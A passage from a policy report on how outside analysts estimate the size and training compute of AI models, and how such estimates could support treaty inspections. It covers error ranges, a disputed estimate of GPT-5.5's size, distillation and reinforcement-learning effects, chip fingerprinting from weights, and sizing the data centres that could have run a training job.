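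An analyst who has the weights can calculate N almost exactly, and the remaining differences are matters of convention. OpenAI's *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), which introduced the factor of six, leaves the embedding table, which converts each token into a list of numbers, out of N. Its compute estimate also leaves out the work of relating each token to earlier ones. That work is a small part of the total as long as the number of tokens in the text is less than about twelve times the model's width, which is the length of each token's list. For a width of 5,120, the limit is about 61,000 tokens.

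A parameter count alone is a poor guide to training compute. *UberWeb* (2026), a study of multilingual training data, lists two models with 8 billion parameters each. DatologyAI trained one on 1 trillion tokens, and Alibaba trained the other, Qwen3-8B, on 36 trillion. Qwen3-8B therefore took 36 times as much compute to train, although the two models' weights files are about the same size.

### Inferring the number of training tokens

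The usual way to find D is to look up what the developer has published. *Hugging Carbon* (2026), which estimates the emissions from training open models, takes its training details from model descriptions, documentation and papers. This doesn't work if the developer publishes nothing or lies.

An analyst could instead guess the number of training tokens from what other developers use. Ten other models in *UberWeb*'s list trained on between 9 and 36 trillion tokens, so a guess of 18 trillion would be within a factor of two for all ten, but 18 times too high for DatologyAI's model. A developer with a secret run may also train models in unusual ways, so the industry average is weak evidence about it.

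The embedding table might offer a more direct clue. Each row belongs to one token, and training changes the row when that token appears in the text. In *How Many Bytes Has a BPE Model Seen?*, Zhang, Tong and colleagues (2026) used this to estimate how often the 256 tokens that stand for single bytes, the basic units of stored text, had appeared in the training of four open models. They measured each row's norm, or length as a vector. They used rows that training had never changed to set a zero point, and ordinary tokens to derive a curve relating norm to frequency, with the frequencies estimated from 540 megabytes of public text.

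The method reliably distinguished byte values that never appeared in the training data from those that appeared often. Valid text cannot contain 13 of the 256 byte values, and in all four models exactly those 13 rows had norms far below the rest. Readings of how often a byte value appeared were much less reliable. The norm grows with frequency up to a point and then, in three of the models, shrinks again, and the turning point varies between models. Compared with the estimate from public text, the typical reading was off by about 12% for one model, off by a factor of four for another, and more than 50 times too low for the other two.

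The curve relates a row's norm to the token's share of the training text, so even a perfect reading would not have given the total number of training tokens. A developer that trained twice as long on the same mix would leave those shares unchanged. To turn shares into counts for Alibaba's Qwen3.8, Zhang and colleagues used the total of 36 trillion tokens that Alibaba had reported for the older Qwen3. Estimating a model's total directly would require calibrating the method on many models with known totals, which they did not attempt.

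Other work on weights recovers the kind of training data but not the amount. *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights* (Morris, Yin and colleagues, 2025) compares a model before and after fine-tuning (further training on a smaller, specialised set of text) and picks out public documents that could have produced the change. On a news classification task, training on these documents gave 80% accuracy, against 65% for random documents and a benchmark of 88%. *WARP* (Huang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) estimates the proportions of different subjects in the fine-tuning data. Its best average errors were about 5 percentage points for BERT-base and 10 for GPT-2-small, both small, old models. Both methods also need the original model, and a model trained secretly from scratch would have no public original to compare it with.

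An analyst could also estimate a model's training compute from its performance. A language model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, falls predictably as training compute grows. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, calculate from DeepMind's 2022 "Chinchilla" experiments that 14.4% more compute lowers the loss by 2%. If a suspected developer had used the same data and methods as those experiments, its model's loss would give a precise estimate of compute. But better data or methods also lower the loss. On the same curve, a developer whose data and methods gave a 10% lower loss for the same compute would seem to have used twice as much.

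None of these studies tested an estimate of the total number of tokens used to train a large model, so they provide no error rate for D. The calculations below assume an error of a factor of three either way.

### Estimating size through an interface

An analyst without the weights must also estimate N. Three methods from 2026 do this in different ways, and their designers tested all three on open models.

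*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) measures how many obscure facts a model can recall. A model has to store facts such as the year a minor museum opened, because it can't work them out as it can the answer to a reasoning problem. Earlier research estimates that models can store roughly 2 to 4 bits of factual knowledge per parameter, so a model needs more parameters to recall more facts.

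Li wrote 1,400 questions in seven tiers of obscurity, mostly with the help of an AI model and public databases, and removed 89 as ambiguous or wrong. Some ask for founding years, and others name a computer scientist and ask for the person's field and one piece of their work. Another AI model marks the answers. Li then fitted a straight line between the score and the logarithm of the parameter count for 93 open models, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters. Each tenfold increase in size adds about 16 percentage points to the score, and size accounts for 91% of the variation in scores.

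Li tested the line by leaving out each model in turn and predicting its size from the other 92. The median error was a factor of 1.48. Predictions were within a factor of two for 72% of the models and a factor of three for 86%. The 90% prediction interval extends a factor of 3.2 either way, so its upper end is about ten times its lower end. These results come from a revised version, in which Li dropped a penalty for wrong answers after critics questioned the first estimates.

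The errors are systematic. The method estimated three 70-billion-parameter models, all built on Meta's Llama 3 family, at 3.5 to 7 times their true size. The largest error was for Nemotron-70B, which Nvidia had given extensive further training. Averaging estimates across several models from one family would therefore not remove the error. Li also excluded models that refused too many questions or that later training had degraded, so the error rate for an unfamiliar model could be higher. Only two calibration models have more than about a trillion parameters, so estimates for the largest models rely on extrapolating the fitted line.

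Refusals affect the size estimates even for models that Li kept. On one of the harder tiers, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 refused 85% of the questions, while the earlier Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused 15%. Sonnet 4's overall score was 21.5 points lower than 3.7 Sonnet's. On Li's line relating score to size, that gap corresponds to a more than twentyfold difference in size, but Li attributes most of the gap to refusals. A developer could therefore make a large model look smaller by training it to say "I don't know".

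Nikolić (2026), in *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization*, tests models on texts that almost every developer's training data should contain, such as *Alice in Wonderland*, the Bible and the US Constitution. The model receives a fragment of 4 to 24 words and has to predict the next word. The test covers 37 famous texts and four obscure ones for comparison, and takes 123,000 queries per model. Larger models predict the next word correctly more often.

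This works only if different models have had similar exposure to the texts. Nikolić could not inspect the training data to check this, but found that models strongly agreed on which famous texts were easiest to continue, with an average rank correlation of 0.91, compared with 0.43 for the obscure texts.

On 19 dense models, which use all their parameters for every token, size explained 95% of the variation, and all held-out predictions were within a factor of two. Nikolić therefore halves each estimate to get a lower bound. A separate statistical test compares the model with dense models of known size to find the largest one that the model clearly outperforms. The final bound is the higher of the two results.

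Nikolić then applied the bounds to 16 mixture-of-experts models not used in the calibration. No bound exceeded the model's true size, but the bounds ranged from 11% to 86% of the total. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Pro, which has a trillion parameters, got a bound of 111 billion. Sixteen successes are also a small sample, since a method that failed one time in six would still pass 16 tests in a row about 5% of the time. The method also assumes that nobody is trying to defeat it. A developer could lower the bound by making the model forget famous books.

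*Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (Ellis, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measures a model's structure rather than what it has memorised. Its method, NightVision, needs an interface that reports the probability of each token it returns. NightVision first sends thousands of strange prompts that make the model's next token hard to predict, and infers the model's width from patterns in the probabilities. It then sends long prompts and times the responses. Models with more layers take longer to respond, so NightVision uses the timing and the width to estimate depth, and from that the parameter count.

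Ellis and colleagues tested NightVision on 32 open models. Its width estimates were off by 23% on average. For models above three billion parameters, the average error in the parameter count was about 53% when they supplied the true width and about 65% when they estimated the width too.

The test covered only models of up to 30 billion parameters. A dense model of that size would have to train on about 56 trillion tokens to reach 10^25 FLOP, more than any model in *UberWeb*'s list, so the test provides little evidence about models near a cap at that level. The method is also expensive and conspicuous because it typically took about 400 billion tokens per model, which would cost $400,000 at an illustrative price of a dollar per million tokens. Ellis and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test the timing step on commercially deployed mixture-of-experts models. A company's choice of hardware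 and software would also affect the timing.

### How the errors combine

All three studies checked parameter counts against known values, but none checked a compute estimate, so the error in a compute estimate has to be estimated by combining the errors in its inputs.

DeepSeek-V3, an open model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, is a useful example because the company published both inputs. It has 37 billion active parameters, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens:

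C ≈ 6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

If DeepSeek had released the weights but kept the token count secret, and an analyst could estimate the count only to within a factor of three, the estimate of training compute would range from 1.1 to 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP. Because that whole range lies between 10^24 and 10^25, the estimate would be good enough to support an accusation under a cap of 10^24 and to reject one under a cap of 10^25. The rejection would be fragile, because the top of the range is only about 1.4% below the cap, and an allowance for long texts like the 6% one for Llama 3.1 405B would raise it above 10^25.

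If the analyst also knows N only to within a factor of three, the two errors multiply. In the worst case, both are at their limit in the same direction and the estimate is off by a factor of nine. Independent errors rarely do this, so the usual approach is to combine their logarithms as a root sum of squares:

log F = √((log F_N)² + (log F_D)²)

Here F_N and F_D are the error factors for parameters and tokens. If both are 3, F is 3^√2, or about 4.7. If each factor of 3 gives a 90% interval and the errors are normally distributed on a logarithmic scale, a factor of 4.7 gives a 90% interval for compute. The analyst's central estimate would have to be at least 4.7 × 10^25 FLOP for the whole interval to lie above a cap of 10^25 FLOP.

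Mixtures of experts add uncertainty because the formula uses active parameters, while the interface methods mostly detect total parameters. Among the mixtures of experts in Li's test, total parameters explained 67% of the variation in scores and active parameters explained 41%. The ratio of total to active parameters varies widely. In Nikolić's sample, it is about 6 for Baidu's ERNIE 4.5 (300 billion total, 47 billion active) and about 27 for Alibaba's Qwen3-Next (80 billion total, 3 billion active). An analyst who assumed a ratio of 13 would be within about a factor of two for both.

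The table applies these assumptions to DeepSeek-V3, with the central estimate at the true value.

| What the analyst knows | Error factor | Range in 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Active parameters exactly, tokens within a factor of 3 | 3 | 1.1 to 9.9 |
| Active parameters and tokens within a factor of 3 each | 4.7 | 0.7 to 16 |
| Total parameters and tokens within a factor of 3 each, ratio of total to active within a factor of 2 | 5.5 | 0.6 to 18 |

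The analyst could settle the question for either cap with access to the weights, but for neither with only an interface, because the range would then include both 10^24 and 10^25.

The errors may also be correlated. A model may recall many facts because it is large or because its developer trained it for a long time. An analyst who used the same test scores to estimate both N and D could overestimate both, and the combined error would be closer to a factor of nine than to 4.7.

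A lower bound on parameters can also lead to an overestimate of compute. Nikolić gives a correct lower bound of 405 billion for DeepSeek-V3.1, a later version of V3 with about 670 billion parameters in total. But an analyst who used this bound as N with V3's token count would get 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, about eleven times the true figure for V3. An accuser might present this estimate as a cautious minimum, even though a lower bound on total parameters is not a lower bound on compute.

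### Lawful models that look too large

The formula also assumes that the developer trained the whole model from scratch. Suppose a company downloads DeepSeek-V3 and fine-tunes it on 100 billion tokens. The fine-tuning takes about 2.2 × 10^22 FLOP, but producing the finished weights took almost 150 times as much in total. Under a cap of 10^24 FLOP, a correct estimate of the model's total training compute would lead to an accusation against the company, even though it did only a tiny part of the training.

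The company might have used even less. Many developers fine-tune a model by training a small add-on, called an adapter, while the original parameters stay fixed. *Hugging Carbon* therefore counts only the parameters that change and adds an allowance for running text through the rest.

Li's questions offer a way to detect reuse through an interface. When two models both get an obscure question wrong, they rarely give the same wrong answer unless they are related. For models from different companies, the typical rate of identical wrong answers is zero. Li treats a rate of 30% or more as a sign of shared weights, and 10% to 30% as a sign of a common ancestor or of training on another model's output. GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro, both from OpenAI, had a rate of 56%.

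This evidence is only suggestive. Many of Li's comparisons within a model family rely on a few dozen shared wrong answers or fewer, and outsiders cannot check the results for closed models. ERNIE 4.5 had rates of 36% to 50% with four models from four developers. It cannot have inherited its weights from all of them, and Li suggests that Baidu trained it on a mix of other models' outputs. A high rate is therefore a reason for an accuser to look for an earlier model, but it cannot show whether the developer copied the earlier model's weights or trained on its outputs.

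In distillation, a developer trains a small "student" model on text or predictions produced by a larger "teacher" model. In data that Pistillo and Villalobos cite, the best distilled models matched ordinary ones with 60% less training compute. An analyst who inferred compute from such a model's performance, assuming ordinary training, would estimate 2.5 times the true amount. The reduction can be larger, as with MiniMA, a small model that took a fiftieth of the compute of its teacher, a version of Llama 2 with seven billion parameters.

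For a distilled model, 6ND still gives the right result for the student's own training if the analyst has the student's weights and knows its token count. Whether the teacher's compute should also count depends on the definition in the agreement. Pistillo and Villalobos recommend that regulators allow for compute savings of up to about tenfold when a developer has used distillation.

A developer can also enlarge a partly trained model and continue training it, so the early tokens pass through a smaller network. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that this reduces training compute by 20% to 76%. With a 76% reduction, an estimate based on training from scratch would be about four times the actual compute.

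### Reinforcement learning and other late training

Reinforcement learning can make a forensic estimate of training compute too low. In this kind of training, the model produces many answers to a problem, a program or another model scores them, and the developer adjusts the parameters to make good answers more likely. Producing an answer takes about two operations per active parameter for each token, and training on it takes the usual six. The developer may throw most of the answers away, and the weights don't show how many there were.

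For example, suppose DeepSeek had used a model the size of V3 to generate 10 trillion tokens of answers and then trained it on 1 trillion of those tokens. Generating the answers would take about 7.4 × 10^23 FLOP and the training another 2.2 × 10^23, together adding about 29% to the compute used in the original training. An analyst who counted only the original training text would miss all of this added compute. Fact-recall tests would not help much, because practice at solving problems need not teach the model many obscure facts.

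Around the end of 2024, Pistillo and Villalobos reported that fine-tuning typically took less than 1% of the compute used in the original training. That figure is too old to rely on for models that developers train heavily with reinforcement learning. Pistillo and Villalobos also proposed counting fine-tuning towards the American reporting threshold of the time once it exceeded 15% of the original compute. A method whose estimates can be off by a factor of three cannot distinguish 15% extra compute from none, so inspectors would need the developer's records to enforce such a rule.

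## Estimates for undisclosed models and how they held up

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish the size or training compute of their leading models, so outsiders estimate both. Models like these would matter most under an AI agreement. In 2026 there was a dispute over the size of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and Anthropic later said outsiders had overestimated the compute behind its Claude models.

### The dispute over GPT-5.5

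In April 2026 Li, the chief scientist of the start-up Pine AI, posted the first version of the test that infers a model's size from the obscure facts it can recall. Li estimated that GPT-5.5 had 9.7 trillion parameters, about six times as many as the largest open model used to calibrate the test. The 90% interval ran from 3.2 to 29 trillion, but the 9.7 trillion figure spread on social media without the interval. Li later said that AI agents had produced the paper, code and questions in about four days, and that nobody had reviewed the work before it went online.

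Two other researchers reran the code and found two main problems, the first in the scoring. A right answer earned a point, a wrong answer lost one, and a refusal counted as zero. Li's code then averaged the scores within each of the seven difficulty tiers. According to the paper, a tier's average could fall below zero, but the code raised every negative average to zero.

Small models guess wrongly on many hard questions, so this floor raised their scores the most and flattened the line relating score to size. On a flatter line, a high score corresponds to a much larger model. Every ten extra points multiplied the estimated size by about 4.8 with the floor, compared with about 2.3 without it.

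The other problem was that 131 of the 1,400 questions, about 9%, were ambiguous or had wrong answers. About a quarter of the questions on computer scientists used a name that at least two well-cited researchers shared. Another question asked for the highest mountain in Bangladesh, and its official answer predated a more recent survey. A model could lose a point for answering such a question correctly.

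Correcting both problems lowered the estimate for GPT-5.5 to about 1.5 trillion parameters, with a 90% interval from 0.26 to 8.3 trillion. Each side's central estimate was outside the other's interval, although both used the same method and most of the same questions. The intervals reflected how widely the open models scattered around the line under one scoring rule, but not the uncertainty about which rule to use.

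The two researchers did not claim that 1.5 trillion was the true size. They took the change as evidence that the method was too sensitive to scoring choices. Li agreed, said a range would have been more honest than a single number, and published estimates under other choices:

| Points lost for a wrong answer | Floor at zero | Open models used | R² | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
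| 0 | No effect | All | 0.908 | 7.6 | 1.7 | 15.1 |
| 0.5 | Yes | All | 0.920 | 8.3 | 2.8 | 26.7 |
| 0.5 | No | All | 0.878 | 3.1 | 1.8 | 8.6 |
| 1 | Yes | All | 0.917 | 8.8 | 3.6 | 40.8 |
| 1 | No | All | 0.784 | 1.9 | 1.9 | 6.4 |
| 0 | No effect | Mixtures of experts | 0.673 | 10.4 | 2.0 | 22.1 |
| 0.5 | Yes | Mixtures of experts | 0.777 | 8.4 | 2.9 | 26.9 |
| 0.5 | No | Mixtures of experts | 0.826 | 4.2 | 2.3 | 12.3 |
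| 1 | Yes | Mixtures of experts | 0.792 | 7.8 | 3.4 | 33.2 |
| 1 | No | Mixtures of experts | 0.802 | 2.6 | 2.5 | 9.1 |

The last three columns are in trillions of parameters, and R² is the share of the variation in scores that size explains. The first version of the paper used a one-point penalty, the floor and all the open models. Those settings give 8.8 trillion here, not Li's headline figure of 9.7 trillion, because the headline figure came from GPT-5.5 with its reasoning mode on. The figures for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro are too high in every row because Li also used that model to sort the questions by difficulty.

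GPT-5.5's estimated size varies more than fivefold across the table. Even the comparison between companies depends on the scoring rule. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 have the same estimated size under one rule, but GPT-5.5 is about five times larger under another.

### Why a good fit on open models was not enough

Li had chosen the scoring rule that maximised R² on the open models. But R² measures how well a line fits the models used to draw it, and almost all of those were much smaller than the estimates for GPT-5.5. When the two critics tried a penalty of a quarter of a point, R² rose to 0.925, but the resulting sizes for closed models seemed too low to them. A good fit on the open models was therefore not enough to show which scoring rule was right for the closed ones.

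Two open models of known size show where the estimates diverge. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters. The original scoring gave 589 billion and the corrected scoring 564 billion, so the choice of scoring made little difference. For Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model with about 1.04 trillion parameters, the original scoring gave 3.1 trillion and the corrected scoring 0.68 trillion. There are few open models of that size on which to test which scoring gives better estimates, and GPT-5.5 scored higher than Kimi K2.5.

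Closed models may also behave differently from open ones of the same size. In the revised version of the paper, Li estimates Claude Opus 4.6 at about 1.3 trillion parameters without its reasoning mode, Opus 4.7 at 538 billion and Opus 4.8 at 236 billion. The later models refused more questions, so Li treats the estimates for them as lower bounds and does not conclude that Anthropic's models were shrinking.

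The revised version drops the penalty for wrong answers, which makes the floor irrelevant, and reports ranges. Its central estimate for GPT-5.5 is 4.7 trillion parameters, with a 90% range of 1.5 to 15.1 trillion. In April, scoring without the penalty gave 7.6 trillion. Removing faulty questions changed the estimates for leading models by less than 5%, so most of the drop must have another cause, perhaps the four models Li added to the calibration.

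### Epoch AI's estimates of training compute

The dispute over GPT-5.5 was only about its parameter count. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development, also estimates training compute. Its *Data on AI Models* uses developers' published figures where they exist, and otherwise estimates compute from a model's architecture and training data, or from the chips used and the length of the training run. Epoch labels a record "confident" if it considers the record accurate to within a factor of 3 in either direction, "likely" if within a factor of 10, and "speculative" if within a factor of 30.

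These margins are large for an agreement with a fixed cap. Under a cap of 10^26 FLOP, a confident estimate would have to exceed 3 × 10^26 FLOP for its whole range to lie above the cap, and a speculative estimate would have to exceed 3 × 10^27 FLOP.

Epoch AI has had to infer the training compute of some closed models from their performance. In its list of models above 10^25 FLOP, it puts Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus at 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP, a low-precision estimate based on benchmark scores. Even if that estimate were accurate to within a factor of three, the true figure could be anywhere from 5.3 × 10^24 to 4.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which is either below or above the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP.

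A company's total spending is a poor guide to the size of any one training run. Josh You of Epoch AI reports in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, against $433 million in all of 2023. At an illustrative price of $2 an hour for an H100 chip running at 40% of its peak speed, a run of 10^26 FLOP would cost about $140 million, less than 2% of that quarter's spending.

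### Anthropic's correction

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most Claude models released that year had taken less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and that public estimates had typically been too high. His co-founder Sam McCandlish said that some had taken far less, according to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). A post in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) on LessWrong noted that the 10^26 figure includes reinforcement learning.

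Anthropic had already made a similar correction in March 2025. After the writer Ethan Mollick published a piece on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the company told him that Sonnet was not a 10^26 FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train (quoted in Willison, 2025).

The December statement gives no figures for individual models, and the word "most" allows for some larger runs. A developer accused of breaking a cap would have a reason to give a low number, so a similar statement could not clear that developer. Anthropic's motives seem different, though. According to IT之家, the company has recommended since June that the regulatory threshold be lowered to 10^25 FLOP, and McCandlish expects this to affect Anthropic more than most other developers.

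Vladimir Nesov, who had published estimates for the Claude Opus 4 models, revised them the next day in a reply to backslashN. He had guessed 3 × 10^26 FLOP for the initial training. His assumptions were about 650 billion active parameters and 120 training tokens for each one. If r is the number of tokens per active parameter, D is rN, and the usual formula becomes:

C ≈ 6rN²

With 120 tokens per parameter and 650 billion active parameters, the estimate is 3.0 × 10^26 FLOP. Nesov now thinks that 60 tokens per parameter and 450 billion active parameters are more likely, which gives 7.3 × 10^25 FLOP, about a quarter of the earlier figure. Compute scales with the square of the parameter count, so lowering that count by about 30% roughly halves the estimate, and halving the tokens per parameter halves it again.

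Nesov had estimated the parameter count partly from Anthropic's prices. He assumed that its chips reached 60% to 70% of their maximum speed when serving customers, but now thinks about 40% is more plausible. At lower efficiency, each answer costs more to produce, so the same price implies a smaller model. He also suspects that Anthropic trained with 16-bit numbers instead of the faster 8-bit format, in which case the same chips would have done fewer operations. An analyst outside the company would find it hard to check any of these assumptions.

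Nesov's new figure also conflicts with Li's. He puts the Opus 4 models at 450 billion active parameters, nearly twice Li's central estimate of the total parameters in Opus 4.8. Nesov's figure may still be too high, or Li's may be too low because the model refused many questions it could have answered. The disagreement shows that two published estimates can settle little about a model's size.

### How better training methods inflate estimates

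According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), Kaplan attributes the low figures to rapid algorithmic progress, meaning improvements in model design, data and training methods that let developers reach the same ability with less compute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, 2025) estimates the gain at about sixfold a year.

This creates a predictable error when analysts infer compute from ability. They compare a new model with older ones of known compute and estimate how much compute the older methods would have needed to match it. If the new model's methods are t years ahead of those in the comparison, the estimate is too high by a factor of about 6^t. For example, if a developer used 3 × 10^25 FLOP and methods one year ahead, analysts would estimate 1.8 × 10^26. Under a cap of 10^26, they would accuse the developer of exceeding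 the limit when it had used less than a third of the permitted compute.

Analysts can divide the estimate by six for each year, but that factor is uncertain. If progress were fourfold a year, dividing by 36 after two years would make the estimate 2.25 times too low. An average rate also misses differences between companies. McCandlish has said publicly that Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors. If so, a comparison with their models would exaggerate Anthropic's compute even if all those models were new.

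Reinforcement learning makes ability an even less reliable guide. Radar Digital reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss after their initial training on text but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal index of ability. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3, a model trained to reason, but scored 137, while o3 scored 149.

The extra training behind such gains can be small. Epoch AI estimated that the reasoning training of o1, an earlier OpenAI model, probably took less than 10% of the compute used in GPT-4o's initial training. Epoch AI also argues that GPT-5's final training run used less compute than GPT-4.5's, so a stronger model can come from a smaller run. But the compute used for reasoning training was growing about tenfold every three to five months when Epoch wrote about o1, so analysts cannot assume that it remains a small part of the total.

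Measuring the loss instead avoids mistaking gains from reinforcement learning for a larger initial run. But Kaplan points out that this loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, so an estimate based on it would leave out the compute spent at that stage.

Fact recall seems to avoid much of this problem. Li compared 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026 and found that newer models recalled hardly more facts than older ones of the same size. Scores rose by 0.13 percentage points a month, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. They would have risen by about 1.3 points a month if factual knowledge had followed the trend reported for other abilities, where the size needed for a given performance halves every three and a half months. Li's two critics had tested the same result in the first version and found that it held up. Counting facts may therefore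 be a better way to estimate a new model's size than measuring its general ability.

### If an accuser had relied on the first estimate

Suppose that an agreement with a cap of 10^26 FLOP had been in force in April 2026, and that a government had used Li's first estimate to accuse OpenAI of exceeding it. To convert total parameters to compute, assume, hypothetically, that one parameter in 13 was active and that OpenAI trained GPT-5.5 on 30 trillion tokens. The table uses the error factor of 5.5 calculated earlier for an analyst with access only to an interface. It also assumes that the other three claims in the case (that the run was undeclared, that the country is right and that the site is right) are each 80% likely if the claims before them are true.

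| Estimate of GPT-5.5's size | Parameters (trillions) | Compute (FLOP) | Chance it exceeded the cap | Chance that all four claims are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li's first version | 9.7 | 1.3 × 10^26 | 61% | 31% |
| Li's revised version | 4.7 | 6.5 × 10^25 | 34% | 17% |
| The critics' correction | 1.5 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 6% | 3% |

Only the first estimate would have met the 20% threshold calculated earlier for a worthwhile inspection. An undocumented line of scoring code could have determined whether an inspection took place.

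Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's rule, a request based on a published paper would have been hard to block as frivolous, and inspectors might then have found only a lawful run.

Checking the estimate first would have taken little time. The two critics each spent eight to ten hours reproducing the results, testing alternatives and writing up their findings, using AI tools for much of the coding. That would barely fit into the 12 hours the chemical weapons rule allows for blocking a request, but would fit easily into the CTBT's 96 hours. It would be safer still for a second laboratory to repeat the estimate before the accuser files a request. A delay of a few days would be unlikely to lose any evidence, because the training run would already be over and the laboratory could query the model through the public interface without telling the developer why.

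The critics could work this quickly because Li had released the code and the questions. A government might want to keep its questions secret so developers could not train models to fail them, but it would then need to share them confidentially with the second laboratory.

Replacing the faulty estimate took longer than finding the fault. Li's revised version covers models released as late as 12 June, so it appeared at least six weeks after the first version, and its range for GPT-5.5 still spans a factor of ten. Rerunning Li's code also could not have tested the assumptions about active parameters and training tokens. Nesov's revision suggests that even a careful estimator can be wrong about these by enough to change the result fourfold.

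## Tracing a model to the data centre that trained it

An accurate compute estimate can show that a model exceeded a cap, but not where it was trained, which inspectors need to know. The weights hold some clues about the chips used, but the accuser needs other evidence to identify the data centre.

### Traces of the chips

Before training starts, the developer fills the model with random numbers, which the chips generate from a starting number called a seed. Training changes these numbers, but according to *SeedPrints*, a study of small biases in models' predictions, the seed's influence remains statistically detectable throughout training.

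In *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell* (Unemployment Labs, November 2026), Will DePue used such remnants to identify chips. DePue recovered traces of the initial values from published weights, then searched about 6 trillion combinations of seeds and hardware layouts for ones that would reproduce those traces. Six models from DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, MiniMax and Ant Group matched Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which companies may not export to China without an American licence. Earlier models from the same four developers matched Nvidia's older Hopper chips.

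The match is very unlikely to be a coincidence. In a search that large, the strongest match expected by chance is about 8 standard deviations, while the strongest evidence for the six models ranged from 49 to 1,385. The method's results also matched the disclosed hardware for all 24 models whose developers had disclosed it.

The method identifies only the type of chip, and sometimes only its family. It can distinguish a B200 from a GB200, which has four more processor cores, but not an H800 from an H100 or H200. It also identifies only the chips that generated the model's starting values. DePue infers that the same chips did the training, but a developer could start a model on one machine and train it on others. A single file can carry traces of two types of chip. Moonshot's Kimi K2.7-Code matches Hopper except for a small part that matches Blackwell.

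In February 2026 an American official said that DeepSeek had trained its next model on Blackwell chips, probably at its data centre in Inner Mongolia, according to Reuters' *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban* (2026). The official expected DeepSeek to remove technical signs of the chips and would not say how the government knew about the chips. DePue's analysis of the weights that DeepSeek published in April supports the claim about the chips but provides no evidence that the training took place in Inner Mongolia, so a request to inspect that site would still depend on the official's undisclosed source.

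A model's design is weaker evidence of the chips used to train it, because a developer with different chips could copy the design. *Pangu Ultra MoE* (2025) describes how Huawei's engineers chose one model's width, number of layers and number of experts to suit the company's Ascend chips. These chips calculate quickly relative to how fast they move data, which favours wide models. *Pangu Pro MoE* (2025) describes how they arranged another model's experts in groups to spread the work evenly across chips. An 8-bit weight format that the H100 handles well may also hint at that chip, but a developer can convert the weights to another format after training.

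An analyst who has only a model's answers can sometimes identify the chips that produced them, because different chips round numbers slightly differently. In *Fingerprinting Inference Systems of Large Language Models*, Wimbauer, Möller and colleagues (2026) always identified which of three Nvidia chips was running a model if its answers involved no random choice. With random choice, average accuracy fell to between 58% and 78%, compared with 33% for guessing. They needed their own copies of the model and its software for comparison, so the method does not work on closed models such as OpenAI's. In *Hardware and Software Platform Inference*, Zhang, Foerster and colleagues (2024) reached 84% to 100% accuracy when they had the model, but could not separate two chips with very similar designs.

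Both methods identify the chips that answer customers' questions, which may be far from the chips that trained the model. Bresnick (2026) describes one such arrangement in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models*. Rounding differences also cannot identify an individual chip, because they are the same across all chips of one hardware model (*Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, 2026). An AI model's weights therefore contain no known equivalent of the serial numbers on the mines in *Oil Platforms*.

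### From compute to the size of a site

The compute estimate itself limits which sites are possible. The number of chips a run needs is

n = C / (r × t)

where C is the training compute, r is the number of useful operations a chip performs per second, and t is the length of the run in seconds. A chip that performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, about 40% of an H100's peak, completes about 3.1 × 10^21 FLOP in 90 days. A run of 10^25 FLOP then needs about 3,200 chips.

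The power needed per chip also includes its share of the servers, network and cooling. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) allows about 1 kilowatt per H100, while *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) allows about 1.5 kilowatts. At 1.4 kilowatts each, 3,200 chips draw roughly 4.5 megawatts (MW).

| Training compute (FLOP) | Chips for 90 days | Power (MW) | Data centres worldwide with at least that much power |
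|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 | 32,000 | 45 | 230 |
| 10^25 | 3,200 | 4.5 | 1,200 |
| 10^24 | 320 | 0.45 | 6,000 |

The last column is a rough calculation from two estimates that Koopmanschap and Barten cite: 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 MW, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW. The figures come from a straight line drawn through the middle of each range on logarithmic scales. On this line, lowering the cap tenfold leaves about five times as many candidate sites.

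The underlying estimates date from 2023. They include data centres without AI chips and probably miss many in China, so the fivefold ratio is more useful than the totals.

A developer willing to train for longer could use a smaller site. A run of 10^25 FLOP spread over a year needs only about 790 chips and 1.1 MW. A developer could also use a small part of a very large site. Google's data centre in Omaha holds the equivalent of 199,000 H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Google Omaha*, and 3,200 chips would be 1.6% of that.

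DePue applied the same arithmetic to models whose size and training data could be estimated. It gave 2,000 to 2,500 chips for DeepSeek-V3, a range that includes the 2,048 DeepSeek had disclosed. For Kimi K3, the best estimate was 2,000 to 3,000 Blackwell chips, but the full range was 1,000 to 8,000. The estimate of power use would also span a factor of eight, so a cautious accuser would have to keep many small sites on the list.

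### Satellite images and power records

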